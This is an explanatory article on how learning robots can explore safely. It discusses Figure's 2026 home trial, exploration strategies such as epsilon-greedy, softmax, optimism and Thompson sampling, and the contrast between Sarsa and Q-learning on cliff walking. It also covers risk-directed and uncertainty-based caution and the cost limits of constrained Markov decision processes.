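# Safe exploration by learning robots deployed before their risks and benefits are known

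## Why robots learn on the job and why their risks are not known in advance

A learning robot changes its behaviour in response to the results of its actions, whereas a conventional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed. The learning robot starts with some rough ability, tries things, and keeps what works. Some attempts will fail, and when the robot is heavy and strong, a failure can break things or injure people. Research on *safe exploration* studies how a robot can stay within a safety constraint while it learns, as well as afterwards.

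The risks of a new kind of robot are harder to estimate. Insurers can look up how often family cars injure someone, because people have driven them for a century, but no such record exists for two-legged robots that make beds. Companies have already started selling these machines, so households and manufacturers will find out what the robots do at roughly the same time.

### Learning by trial and error

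The standard account of how a robot could learn to bring tea to an older woman in her flat is *reinforcement learning*, which has four ingredients. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the cup stands, how full it is, where the woman is sitting and how the robot's joints are bent. A real robot has to infer the state from camera images and other sensor readings. An *action* is whatever the robot does next, such as closing its fingers or taking a step. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to results, for example 1 when the cup reaches the woman's hand and 0 when the tea ends up on the floor. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it senses.

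These fit together in a loop. At step *t* the robot senses the state *s*ₜ and its policy picks an action *a*ₜ. The world moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁, and the robot receives a reward *r*ₜ₊₁. The learning program then adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The sum runs over the future because most useful actions earn nothing by themselves. Reaching for the cup is worth doing only because a delivered cup may follow.

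The robot gets evidence only about the actions it takes. Suppose it can hold the cup by the rim or by the handle. It has used the rim ten times and delivered the tea six times. It has used the handle once, and spilled. If it always picks the grip with the best average so far, it will keep using the rim, because the rim's success rate is 0.6 and the handle's is 0. The handle's rate will never change, because the robot won't try it again. But the handle may really work nine times in ten, and the one spill may have been bad luck. In that case, at 20 cups a day, the robot delivers six fewer cups a day on average than it would using the handle.

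The robot could correct this error through *exploration*, which means trying actions to learn their results rather than because they currently look best. A few more attempts with the handle would expose the error. But the robot cannot tell beforehand whether they will do that or only spill more tea and confirm that the handle is a bad grip. Whether the attempts are worth making depends on how much harm a failure would do. Spilling lukewarm tea on a kitchen floor does little harm, but spilling boiling tea in the woman's lap could burn her. A reward of 0 for every spill does not reflect this difference.

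### Freezing, central updates and continuous learning

Fully training a robot to do all this in a laboratory before delivering it is difficult because flats differ. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, in *π0.5* (2025), names generalisation as the biggest challenge in robotics, meaning the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, observes that even designers find it very hard to foresee how a robot will perform in settings only slightly different from those where they tested it, and that results from simulators also transfer imperfectly. The most informative trials therefore tend to take place where the robot will work. Manufacturers can use those trials to very different degrees.

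One arrangement is to train the policy and then freeze it, so that the robot acts in the home without learning or exploring. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, did this in its September 2026 home trial. Park (2026) reports in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean account of the trial, that Figure used one fixed version of the trained network for each chore in all 30 homes, did not adjust it to suit a particular home, and did not use the test results to pick the version. A large safety advantage of freezing is that people deploy the same policy they tested. The robot can still be unpredictable, because a new home can put it in a state unlike anything in its training, and the frozen policy will still produce some action there.

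Under central updating, the company collects records from robots in the field, trains a new policy at headquarters, and sends it to the whole fleet. According to Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile written for investors, Figure's training data include logs of real-world robot performance, and deployed robots receive new capabilities over the air every week. The company can test each release before sending it out, but if testing misses a fault, every robot has it by the next morning. Central updating can also involve exploration, even though no robot alters its own policy, because a company that wants informative records may have some of its robots try unproven actions in customers' homes.

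The last possibility is continuous learning on the robot itself. The tea robot spills on Monday and holds the cup differently on Tuesday, without an engineer stepping in. A robot that learns this way adapts fastest to the flat and to the woman's habits. But a safety tester has no fixed policy to test, because the policy the robot uses on Friday did not exist on Monday. Any assurance has to cover how the robot learns, including every policy it may pass through. What Figure has made public is consistent with freezing and central updating, but much of the theory of safe exploration concerns robots that learn as they act.

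### Robots at work in late 2026

Most working robots are still conventional. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, cites the International Federation of Robotics for a figure of five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9%. Humanoids are still few, but shipments are rising. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, put shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and give a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Shipments would then have grown 33-fold in two years but would still equal less than 2% of the industrial robots in operation in 2025.

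The best-documented humanoid job so far was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Salvador reports that Figure's earlier model spent ten months there in 2025 placing sheet-metal parts for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours. BMW installed additional safety barriers and partitions for the pilot.

Homes have no partitions. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was running its robots there "without any new training". The robots had learned the three chores elsewhere; what was new to them was the homes, the toys, the towels and the bedding. Figure compared two policies that differed in one respect. One began its training on the chores from random settings, and the other began from a network already trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour.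 Park gives the counts:

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | all 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | pillows and duvet corners at the head, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All chores | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

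Figure gave no partial credit, so a robot that put away twelve of thirteen toys failed. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, relied on data from the place where it was to work. The new model succeeded in 56% of its trials without any such data, which is a big step. However, 极客公园 (GeekPark) reported in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that Figure's peers deny the model generalises at all. Either way, the 44% of trials that failed are the practical reason for robots to learn on the job.

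The trial measured the robots' ability and is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. When a person had to step in for safety, Figure stopped the attempt and scored it as a failure. That rule is strict and fair, but it means the 183 failures include both robots that ran out of time handling a towel and robots that somebody had to stop. Figure also rented the homes for the trial, so probably no family was living there with the robot.

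Families are the next customers for robots. 1X takes orders for its NEO home robot at $20,000 or $499 a month and has promised the first US deliveries in 2026. NEO arrives with what 1X calls basic autonomy, according to Salvador, and owners can book a remote human expert to supervise harder chores. Another firm, Sunday, plans a trial release for late 2026, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*. In October, Frandino's Reuters report *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* described a San Francisco company that is counting on humanoids to provide a house-cleaning service.

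### Experimental technology and the control dilemma

Machines at this stage are what the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls *experimental* technology. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he defines a technology as experimental if there is so little operational experience with it that people cannot straightforwardly judge its social benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not.

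Van de Poel admits that it is hard to separate experimental technologies from established ones, and that the experience needed depends on the effect being judged. Nuclear power has been in use for over fifty years, which is plenty for some purposes but very little for judging waste that must stay sealed for up to 10,000 years. By the same reasoning, a welding arm behind a fence is an established technology, while a humanoid robot in a flat is experimental, even if the same model has already worked in a car plant.

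Even if nobody was hurt during the 1,250 hours at BMW's car plant, that record would be compatible with an accident rate that no household would accept. The hours amount to about seven months of work at forty hours a week. If the hazard per hour was constant, dividing three by the number of accident-free hours, a standard rule of thumb, gives the highest accident rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. The result is one accident in about 417 hours, and a home robot working three hours a day would work 417 hours in less than five months. It is also uncertain whether hours worked behind partitions count as evidence about a sitting room.

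Tests before delivery reveal only some of a robot's risks. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* reports that Figure puts each of its current robots through more than 80 functional tests, with thousands of squats and shoulder presses. Such tests will find a weak joint, but they will not show whether a woman with poor balance gets into the habit of leaning on the robot. Studies of older care robots help a little more. Salvador cites a 2025 review of 41 such studies, which found benefits for depression and quality of life along with concerns about safety and usability. But the review covered several types of machine, and it does not establish that the humanoids now on the market can safely give personal care.

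David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why waiting until a technology's effects are clear can fail. In van de Poel's summary of Collingridge's *control dilemma*, a technology is easy to change in its early phase, when people do not yet know its social effects. By the time they do, society has often built so much around the technology that changing it is hard. Home robots are in the early phase now. In a later phase, care homes might have cut their night staff and families might have moved further from ageing parents because they assumed the robots would be there.

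Central updating probably helps with faults in the robots' policy, since a company can rewrite every robot's software overnight. But it does not resolve the whole dilemma, because a software update cannot reverse a decision to let the night staff go.

Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to better predict a technology's effects early on. Van de Poel considers this laudable but limited, because surprises will remain and prediction tends to focus on thrilling but very unlikely scenarios, such as the "grey goo" of self-copying nanorobots that eat the planet, at the expense of duller problems that matter more. The alternative is to introduce a technology such as a robot gradually, watch what happens, and use the lessons to improve both the technology and the way it enters society. Van de Poel traces this trial-and-error approach to Karl Popper's piecemeal social engineering and to the political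 scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that planners with limited knowledge do best to take small steps and learn from their errors.

### Risk, uncertainty and severe uncertainty

How much people can predict depends on the kind of ignorance involved. Under *risk*, they can list the possible outcomes and have trustworthy probabilities for them. A manufacturer that has worn out ten thousand gearboxes can state the chance that the next one will fail within a year. *Uncertainty* is broader. Schiaffonati equates it with incomplete knowledge, and people can often still make a rough estimate under it. For example, an engineer who has watched the tea robot handle forty kinds of cup can put a sensible range on the forty-first. *Severe uncertainty* is ignorance that people cannot reliably express in probabilities.

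Schiaffonati's illustration is a building after a gas leak. A team of robots must explore it, map it and report where the victims are, so that human rescuers can reach them quickly. The team could go in with either of two configurations:

- Configuration 1 has long-range sensors and an extended communication range, but the robots are very slow.
- Configuration 2 has short-range sensors and a limited communication range, but the robots are faster.

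Nobody can say in advance which configuration is better. Speed presumably matters more if the building is large and the victims are far apart, and range matters more if the robots would otherwise lose contact with one another. But the rescuers do not know the state of the building, which is why they are sending robots. According to Schiaffonati, there is also no method for predicting from the robots' design how each configuration would perform inside.

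Rescuers with no idea of the odds can still assign a probability of 50% to each configuration, but they would have no experience with which to correct a colleague who said 80%, and the choice of configuration may depend on whose number they use. The definition of severe uncertainty therefore depends on the word "reliably". That word also makes severe uncertainty a condition of present knowledge, which could improve. Schiaffonati mentions techniques for estimating a robot's performance in a setting where it has not yet operated, though these were at an early stage in 2022.

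Machine learning makes the problem worse, because the designers choose only a family of possible models and the training process sets the details. Schiaffonati gives an example from software that lets vehicles recognise places. Engineers found only by experiment that some networks trained to categorise scenes recognised places better than networks trained to recognise objects.

Roboticists usually deal with such ignorance by trial and error. Schiaffonati points out that this suits fragile and critical systems badly, since a flying robot cannot withstand many collisions. The same problem arises with the woman in the flat, because the trials that would turn severe uncertainty into ordinary risk may be too dangerous to run on her.

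### The robot tries actions, and society tries the robot

While a deployed robot tries actions to find out what earns reward, society is learning whether having such machines around does more good than harm. These two explorations can have different results. Van de Poel calls the introduction of any new technology a de facto social experiment, because unforeseen consequences are likely even after every reasonable effort to foresee them, and has drawn up sixteen conditions for conducting such an experiment acceptably.

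Robots with a frozen policy do not explore, but putting them in ten thousand homes is a very large experiment on the residents. A robot that learns to walk inside a laboratory cage explores all day without exposing the public. A care robot that keeps learning on the ward explores while it is also part of an experiment on the people there, and its exploration interferes with society's efforts to learn its risks and benefits.

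Operating experience is evidence about the policy that produced it. A thousand robots that work three hours a day build up more than a million hours in a year, which would be a respectable safety record if the policy stayed the same. If the company replaces the policy every week, only about 21,000 of those hours come from the policy now running. The older hours still have some value because successive policies resemble each other, but how well they apply to the current one is a guess. For a robot that learns continuously, only that robot's recent hours strictly apply, and how quickly they go out of date depends on how boldly it explores.

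## How the choice of exploration strategy changes the danger

An *exploration strategy* is a robot's rule for when to try an action that does not currently look best, and which one to try. Robots with the same body, reward and experience can cause very different amounts of harm if their exploration strategies differ. Under some strategies a robot gets into danger by accident, while under others it is deliberately steered there.

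Most strategies use the *action value*, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the robot's current estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. A *greedy* robot always takes the action with the highest value, so it never explores.

### Random actions and noisy motors

The simplest way to make a greedy robot explore is *epsilon-greedy*. With probability ε, the robot picks an action at random, with all actions equally likely. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value.

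Suppose a robot walks ten steps beside a ledge, choosing its action at random one time in ten (ε = 0.1). It can move forward, back, left or right, and moving right takes it over the edge. A quarter of its random actions go over, so the chance of a fall is 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5% per step. The chance of getting through all ten steps is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, so the robot falls in about 22% of crossings. Over ten crossings, the chance of at least one fall is about 92%.

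Experience of the ledge doesn't make the random steps safer. A robot that has fallen a hundred times may have an excellent estimate of how bad falling is, but epsilon-greedy doesn't use that estimate when it picks a random step. Walking one step further from the ledge helps much more. If the robot also returns to its line whenever it strays, it falls only if it takes two random steps towards the ledge in quick succession, which happens in roughly 0.6% of crossings.

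Real motors take continuous commands, so roboticists often add noise instead of choosing from a list. The robot sends the command

*a* = μ(*s*) + σ*z*

where μ(*s*) is what the policy recommends, *z* is a random draw from a standard bell curve, and σ sets the size of the noise. Small deviations are common and large ones are rare. Suppose the noise shifts each step sideways by a typical 3 cm and the robot corrects its line between steps. If it walks 10 cm from the ledge, it goes over in about 0.4% of ten-step crossings. At 5 cm the figure is 39%. Motor noise that is harmless in the middle of a room can therefore be very dangerous near an edge, or near a person.

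### Letting estimated values guide the choice

*Softmax* uses the action values even when it explores. The robot takes action *a* with probability

*P*(*a* | *s*) = e^(*Q*(*s*,*a*)/τ) / Σ_*b* e^(*Q*(*s*,*b*)/τ)

where the sum runs over all available actions and τ is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature the robot is almost greedy, and at a high one it acts almost at random. Say the three safe actions are worth 0.5 each and stepping off the ledge is worth −1. At τ = 0.1 the robot steps off about once in ten million steps. At τ = 1 it steps off 7% of the time, which is worse than epsilon-greedy.

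The low figure depends on the robot already knowing that falling is bad. Suppose instead that it has learned only that going forward is worth 0.05, and its three untried actions still have a starting value of 0. At τ = 0.1, it has a 21.5% chance of stepping off at each step and falls in 91% of crossings. An epsilon-greedy robot would still fall in 22%. *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Law, 2005) points out that softmax relies on accurate value estimates, which the robot may not have if it has sampled too little. Softmax therefore gives very little protection against new dangers, although it works well against those the robot has learned about.

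The researcher Michel Tokic proposed giving each state its own exploration rate, which rises when the robot's estimates there change a lot. This is *value-difference based exploration*, or VDBE. After each action, the robot updates the rate for the state it was in:

ε_new(*s*) = δ*f* + (1 − δ)ε_old(*s*), with *f* = (1 − e^(−|Δ*Q*|/κ)) / (1 + e^(−|Δ*Q*|/κ))

Δ*Q* is the change in the action value, κ sets how large a change has to be to matter, and δ sets how much one action counts. *f* is 0 when the estimate does not change and approaches 1 as the change grows. A version called VDBE-Softmax uses the exploration rate to decide whether to explore, and softmax to decide what to try. The robot explores more after an unexpectedly bad result beside a ledge, but softmax makes it unlikely to repeat the action that caused that result.

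In *Robust Exploration/Exploitation Trade-Offs in Safety-Critical Applications*, Voos (2012) compared several of these strategies with future service robots in mind. The learner started with no knowledge of its environment, which also changed over time. It had to reach a goal at the lowest cost, and some of its actions carried very high costs. Voos looked at both best-case and worst-case performance because a strategy tuned to do well in expected conditions can still give terrible results when conditions change. VDBE-Softmax was more suitable than epsilon-greedy or softmax because its performance in unexpected situations depended less on getting the exploration setting right. This is useful for a home robot, but it does not mean that the learner avoided the costly actions.

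*Action Selection Methods in a Robotic Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, a later paper by Cruz, Wüppen and colleagues, gives a better idea of the size of the differences. They simulated a robot that had to wipe both sides of a table with a sponge while moving a goblet out of the way. Wiping where the goblet stood, or while holding it, ended the attempt with a reward of −1. The reward was 1 for a clean table and −0.01 for every other step, so the best possible total was 0.86, for a 15-action solution. For each setting, 20 simulated robots made 1,000 attempts each. With good settings, softmax, VDBE and VDBE-Softmax all ended at or near 0.86, while epsilon-greedy never averaged more than 0.7.

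VDBE-Softmax worked about equally well at values of κ from 0.001 to 100, but plain VDBE did not. At low values of κ, exploration made plain VDBE's value estimates fluctuate, the fluctuations raised the exploration rate, and some robots learned very slowly or not at all. A physical robot caught in this loop would keep acting at random in the places where its results were most erratic.

### Optimism, Thompson sampling and curiosity

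The strategies described so far reach untried actions by chance. *Directed* strategies seek them out, usually by adding a bonus to each action's value and taking the action with the highest total. Law describes several such bonuses. One is larger for actions that lead to rarely visited states. Another grows with the square root of the time since the robot last took the action, in case the world has changed since.

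*Optimism in the face of uncertainty* assumes each action is as good as it could plausibly be. In one version, interval estimation, the robot estimates a range for each action's chance of success and takes the action with the highest upper limit. This would fix the tea robot's mistake with the cup handle, because after a single spill the handle could still be the better grip. But a robot that has never stepped off a ledge has no evidence against doing so, so it deliberately steps off because the upper limit for that action is as high as it can be.

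The R-max algorithm takes this idea furthest. It assumes that any action the robot has tried fewer than a set number of times earns the highest possible reward. If that number is five, and the robot treats each of ten squares along the ledge as a separate state, it may fall fifty times before it finishes learning about the ledge. Castronovo, Maes and colleagues (2012) found R-max far from optimal except in problems with few states and a discount factor close to 1. A discount factor that high leaves more chance to recover from bad early decisions, but a broken robot cannot recover. A learner that explores thoroughly enough will provably end up in a trap if there is one to find. Some methods therefore stay optimistic about reward but hand control to a cautious fallback near danger.

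*Thompson sampling* replaces the upper limit with a random draw. The robot assigns a probability to each possible description of the world, draws one description according to those probabilities, and acts as if it were true. Suppose the robot assigns a 5% chance to a firm platform just below the ledge that would make a good shortcut. If it draws once per crossing, it has a 5% chance of stepping off each time and a 40% chance of having done so by the tenth crossing. Thompson sampling chooses an action with the same probability that the action is best, so these chances don't change whether a fall would scratch the robot's foot or break its neck.

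Optimistic and sampling-based methods can achieve near-optimal performance, but they usually rely on returning the robot to its initial state to start again. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (2025) notes that a robot in the real world often cannot do this, so it has to learn from one continuous run while staying safe throughout.

*Curiosity* methods reward the robot for encountering something new. Random Network Distillation, for example, trains one neural network to copy the output of another whose settings are random and fixed. The copy is less accurate in unfamiliar states, and the size of its error is the robot's bonus. *Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes* (2024) credits this method with superhuman scores in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player can go long stretches without a reward. The game has many fatal drops, but a player who falls can start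 again.

A related strategy chooses the action with the highest expected *information gain*, which is the robot's uncertainty before the action minus its average uncertainty afterwards. If the robot considers an apparent ledge equally likely to be a painted line or a real drop, stepping over it reveals which it is and yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can yield. Walking along familiar floor yields none. A robot that maximized only information gain would therefore step over the ledge, unless it could get the same answer more easily by pointing a camera at the floor.

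### Why Sarsa keeps further from the ledge than Q-learning

Exploration also affects which path a robot learns to prefer, if the learning rule takes exploration into account. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic rules for updating action values. Suppose the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′. Both rules move *Q*(*s*, *a*) part of the way towards a target:

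- Q-learning's target is *r* + γ max_*b* *Q*(*s*′, *b*), which uses the best action available in the new state.
- Sarsa's target is *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the robot actually takes next.

Q-learning scores the new state as if the robot will never explore again, whereas Sarsa accounts for future exploration. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate the difference in *Reinforcement Learning* with a walk beside a cliff, where each step loses 1 point and a fall loses 100.

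With those penalties and ε = 0.1, the robot loses 1 point for each step beside the ledge and an average of 2.5 more for falls, or about 35 points over ten steps. A path one step further from the ledge takes two extra steps but leads to a fall in only about 0.6% of crossings, so the robot loses about 13 points, and Sarsa learns to take that path. Q-learning ignores the slips, so it compares 10 points with 12 and learns the path along the edge. The robot then falls in 22% of crossings for as long as it keeps exploring. In *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, Zhong ran both rules on this problem, and Sarsa again chose the path away from the cliff, which took more steps and more time.

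Both rules account for slips that the robot doesn't choose. If it sometimes slides sideways on a wet floor, the slides affect which state *s*′ it reaches, and therefore both targets. The rules differ only in how they treat the robot's own exploration. If a manufacturer trains a robot with Q-learning and then freezes the policy without any random actions, the shorter path along the edge is risky only if the floor makes the robot slip. If the robot keeps exploring after delivery, it follows a path that Q-learning chose without accounting for its random actions. Sarsa's path also moves towards the edge if engineers gradually reduce ε to zero.

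Sarsa's advantage depends on there being a safer route. In the table-cleaning task, its average with epsilon-greedy never exceeded 0.6, compared with 0.7 for Q-learning, probably because the robot could not avoid the hazard. It had to pick up the goblet to clean underneath it, and one wrong action while holding the goblet would end the attempt. Sarsa also does not prevent the first falls, since a robot that starts with no knowledge learns that a ledge is dangerous by going over it.

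### Steering exploration with a measure of risk

Law wanted robots to avoid such falls while they were still learning, and objected that ordinary exploration methods are blind to risk. Law's own method gives each action a risk score:

Risk(*s*, *a*) = λ*H*(*s*, *a*) − (1 − λ) *E*[*R*(*s*, *a*)] / max_*b* |*E*[*R*(*s*, *b*)]|

*H* is the entropy of the action's outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are. *E*[*R*] is the expected immediate reward, which the formula divides by the largest such figure in the same state, ignoring signs. An action is risky if its results are hard to predict or if they tend to be bad, and λ sets the balance. The robot then combines risk with long-term value,

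*U*(*s*, *a*) = *p*(1 − Risk(*s*, *a*)) + (1 − *p*)*Q*(*s*, *a*)

and applies softmax to *U* instead of *Q*. At *p* = 0 this is ordinary softmax, and at *p* = 1 only immediate risk counts. An earlier method that Law describes used entropy in the opposite way, as a bonus, because unpredictable actions lead to a wider variety of states. Whether unpredictability should attract a robot or put it off depends on what a bad outcome would cost.

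Law tested the method in two simulated grid worlds of 400 squares, one with cliffs close to the robot's route and one with cliffs further away. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling, and its moves went astray 20% of the time. When Law supplied an accurate model of the world, intermediate values of *p* did better than ordinary softmax from the start of training.

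The results were weaker when the robot had to learn the model itself. It needed about twice as many attempts to reach the same training score. With Sarsa, risk-directed exploration still beat softmax and the count-based and recency-based bonuses when the cliffs were far away, but it lost that lead when they were close. People would most want the method to work when there is a hazard right beside the robot's route that it knows nothing about in advance.

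Looking only at risk also went badly. At *p* = 1 the robot had little reason to head for the goal and wandered for around 40,000 steps per attempt. It fell roughly once every 57,000 steps, compared with once every 40 for the epsilon-greedy robot beside the ledge, but its attempts were so long that about 70% of them still ended in a fall.

Extreme pessimism can even cause a fall directly. Law recounts an experiment by Chris Gaskett with a learner that judged every action by its worst possible outcome. By that measure every route ended in a fall, so the learner learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square, which avoided the penalty for walking.

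### Caution learned from uncertainty about reward

Law's formula defines risk for the robot. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) asked whether a system could work out cautious behaviour for itself, without anyone labelling states or actions as safe.

The *k-of-N* method uses 2,000 neural networks, each trained from a different random starting point to predict reward from the same experience. The networks agree about familiar situations and tend to disagree about new ones. The method repeatedly draws *N* of the networks, averages the *k* lowest predictions, and improves the policy against that average. A 1-of-20 policy therefore has to do well according to the most pessimistic of twenty networks, while 10-of-10 adds no pessimism because it averages all ten predictions. This method avoids actions on which the networks disagree, whereas an optimistic explorer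 would be drawn to them.

In the first test, the system saw handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and an eleventh action, "ask for help", always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothes, for which no digit could be right. An ordinary policy asked for help less than 2% of the time. When the researchers computed a 1-of-20 policy for one picture at a time, it asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters. Many of the letters it labelled as digits looked like digits, such as *o* and *s*. When they computed a single policy for all the clothing pictures at once, it asked for help on only 29% of them. On real digits, the most cautious policies asked for help less than 2% of the time, so their caution lost them little reward in familiar situations.

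Other tests made the cautious choice harder to spot. In one, policies were penalized for asking for help when it was unavailable. The cautious policies stopped asking and chose answers with smaller penalties for mistakes. In another, a simulated car that had trained on a road with obstacles only on the verges encountered obstacles in its lane. An ordinary policy drove at almost full speed. The more cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds, because some of the networks had generalized the collision penalty from the verge to the road.

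The caution came from the car's experience of both harmless-looking roads and harmful collisions, which some networks combined. A robot that had never experienced a harmful collision would have had nothing to generalize from. In the digit test, networks trained on only 1% of the images produced no extra caution, however pessimistic the setting, because they hadn't yet learned that asking for help reliably brings a reward. With 10% of the images, the caution returned. A new robot may therefore be least cautious at the start, when it has the least experience.

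The method cannot yet protect the woman in the flat. It assumes that the system can predict the physical effects of its actions and is uncertain only about how good or bad they are, but a robot beside a ledge may be unable to predict whether its foot will slip. The experiments also tested policies that no longer learned after training, so they show how a robot might behave in an unfamiliar situation, not how it could explore one safely. Mohammedalamen and colleagues see automated caution as a complement to human judgement and safety planning.

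### Less exploration is not always safer

A robot that explores less will usually have fewer accidents in a single crossing. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the chance of a fall beside the ledge from 22% to 2.5%. Over a longer period, exploring less may not reduce accidents, because a robot that stops exploring keeps facing the risks of its current behavior.

Suppose a robot's usual route carries a 1% risk of a fall per crossing because the floor is uneven. Another route is equally likely to be completely safe or no better than the first, and trying it carries a one-off 5% risk of a fall. Over *n* later crossings, a robot that keeps to its usual route can expect 0.01*n* falls. A robot that tries the new route, and uses it if it turns out to be safe, can expect 0.05 + 0.005*n*. Exploring therefore reduces the expected number of falls only if the robot makes more than ten later crossings.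 Over 500 crossings, it roughly halves the number, from 5 to about 2.5. If the trial could kill someone, though, counting falls would be the wrong way to compare the two choices.

The robot's surroundings may also change. If someone fits a railing beside a route the robot has learned to avoid, it will not find out if it never explores. If its usual route becomes slippery, it may find out by falling, but a frozen policy would then send it the same way again. A bonus for actions it hasn't tried recently would lead it to discover such changes. But as Law points out, that bonus also draws the robot back to cliffs it had no need to visit.

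The table-cleaning experiment offers some support for moderate exploration. Cruz and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.01 to 0.2 and got the best results with 0.05 and 0.1. Their measure combined failures with wasted steps, so it doesn't show that the lowest setting caused more accidents. Large penalties for early safety violations can also leave a learner stuck with a mediocre policy, according to a research summary on Mila's *Samer Nashed* page.

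Researchers have given opposite advice about when a robot should take risks. In Law's account, Ralph Neuneier and Oliver Mihatsch suggested that a learner should be bold at first, to gather information, and become more cautious as it learns. Peter Geibel's algorithm starts by looking for the policy with the least risk, then gives more weight to reward, stopping when the number of safe states begins to shrink. Boldness at the start makes sense in a simulator, where falls do no damage, but Geibel's order is much easier to defend for a robot that learns in somebody's flat.

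Exploration can also make a robot safer. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that the area in which a robot can operate safely and the accuracy of its model depend on each other. A larger area gives the robot more varied data, which improves the model, and a better model can show that more of the surroundings are safe.

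*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) describes a controller that checks each command with a *control barrier function*, a formula that measures how close the system is to leaving the safe region. When the learned model is so uncertain that no command passes the check, the controller explores, using the same formula to choose commands whose results will help it become safe again. This provably keeps the system safe without a backup controller, even if the learned model starts with no useful knowledge of how the system moves. The proof still depends on the barrier function, so somebody has to specify beforehand which states count as unsafe.

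## What it means to say that exploration is safe

Whether a robot's exploration is safe depends on what we count as harm, how much of it we accept, and whether we apply that limit while the robot is still learning.

### Scoring harm separately from reward

The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It keeps the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning and adds a *cost*, a second number that scores harm. The designers also set a *safety budget*, *d*, which is the most cost they will allow. Let *R* be the total reward from one run of the task, or *episode*, and let *C* be the total cost, *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_T, over its *T* steps. The problem is to find the policy π that

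maximises E_π[*R*] subject to E_π[*C*] ≤ *d*

where E_π is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce. For the tea robot, delivered cups would count towards *R*, and scalds and collisions towards *C*.

Many versions discount later costs just as they discount later rewards, which is hard to justify for injuries. With a discount factor of 0.99, a scald at step 500 would count less than 1% as much as a scald at the start.

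Designers could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, as the cliff-walking problem does with its 100 points for a fall, but choosing the size of the penalty is hard. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward by running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred massive costs. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that designers cannot check before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want, but can state a budget directly.

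### Four ways to limit cost

A budget for the average cost is the most common safety constraint, but there are stricter ones. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) set out seven forms in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and other researchers use constraints on the worst cases. Four kinds of limit matter most for robots:

- *Expected cost*: the average total cost of a run is at most *d*.
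- *Probability of any violation*: the chance that the robot does something unsafe at any point in a run is at most *p*.
- *Every step*: the cost *c*ₜ never exceeds a fixed limit at any step, with probability 1.
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR): the average total cost over the worst fraction α of runs is at most a set limit.

Suppose robot A spills a little tea on every run, a harm scored as 1. Robot B spills nothing in 999 of 1,000 runs and scalds the woman in the other, a harm scored as 1,000. Both robots average 1 per run. Over the worst 1% of 1,000 runs, which is ten runs, A still averages 1, but B averages 100 because one run scores 1,000 and the other nine score 0.

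| Example of a limit | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 1 | passes | passes |
| At most a 1% chance of any cost | fails (100%) | passes (0.1%) |
| No single step costs more than 1 | passes | fails |
| Average of at most 10 over the worst 1% of runs | passes (1) | fails (100) |

At 20 cups a day, B would scald the woman about once every seven weeks. An average-cost budget does not distinguish this from a daily mess on the floor. A limit on the probability of any cost favours B, because it does not depend on how severe the harm is. Designers could fix that by limiting only the probability of a scald. CVaR does depend on severity, but the result also depends on the chosen fraction of worst runs. Over the worst 10%, B's cost averages only 10, so B would pass.

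The every-step limit rules out B only because it applies to every possible outcome. Some researchers instead limit the *expected* cost at each step. If B's accident were equally likely at any of 1,000 steps, and A's spills were spread just as evenly, both would have an expected cost of 0.001 per step.

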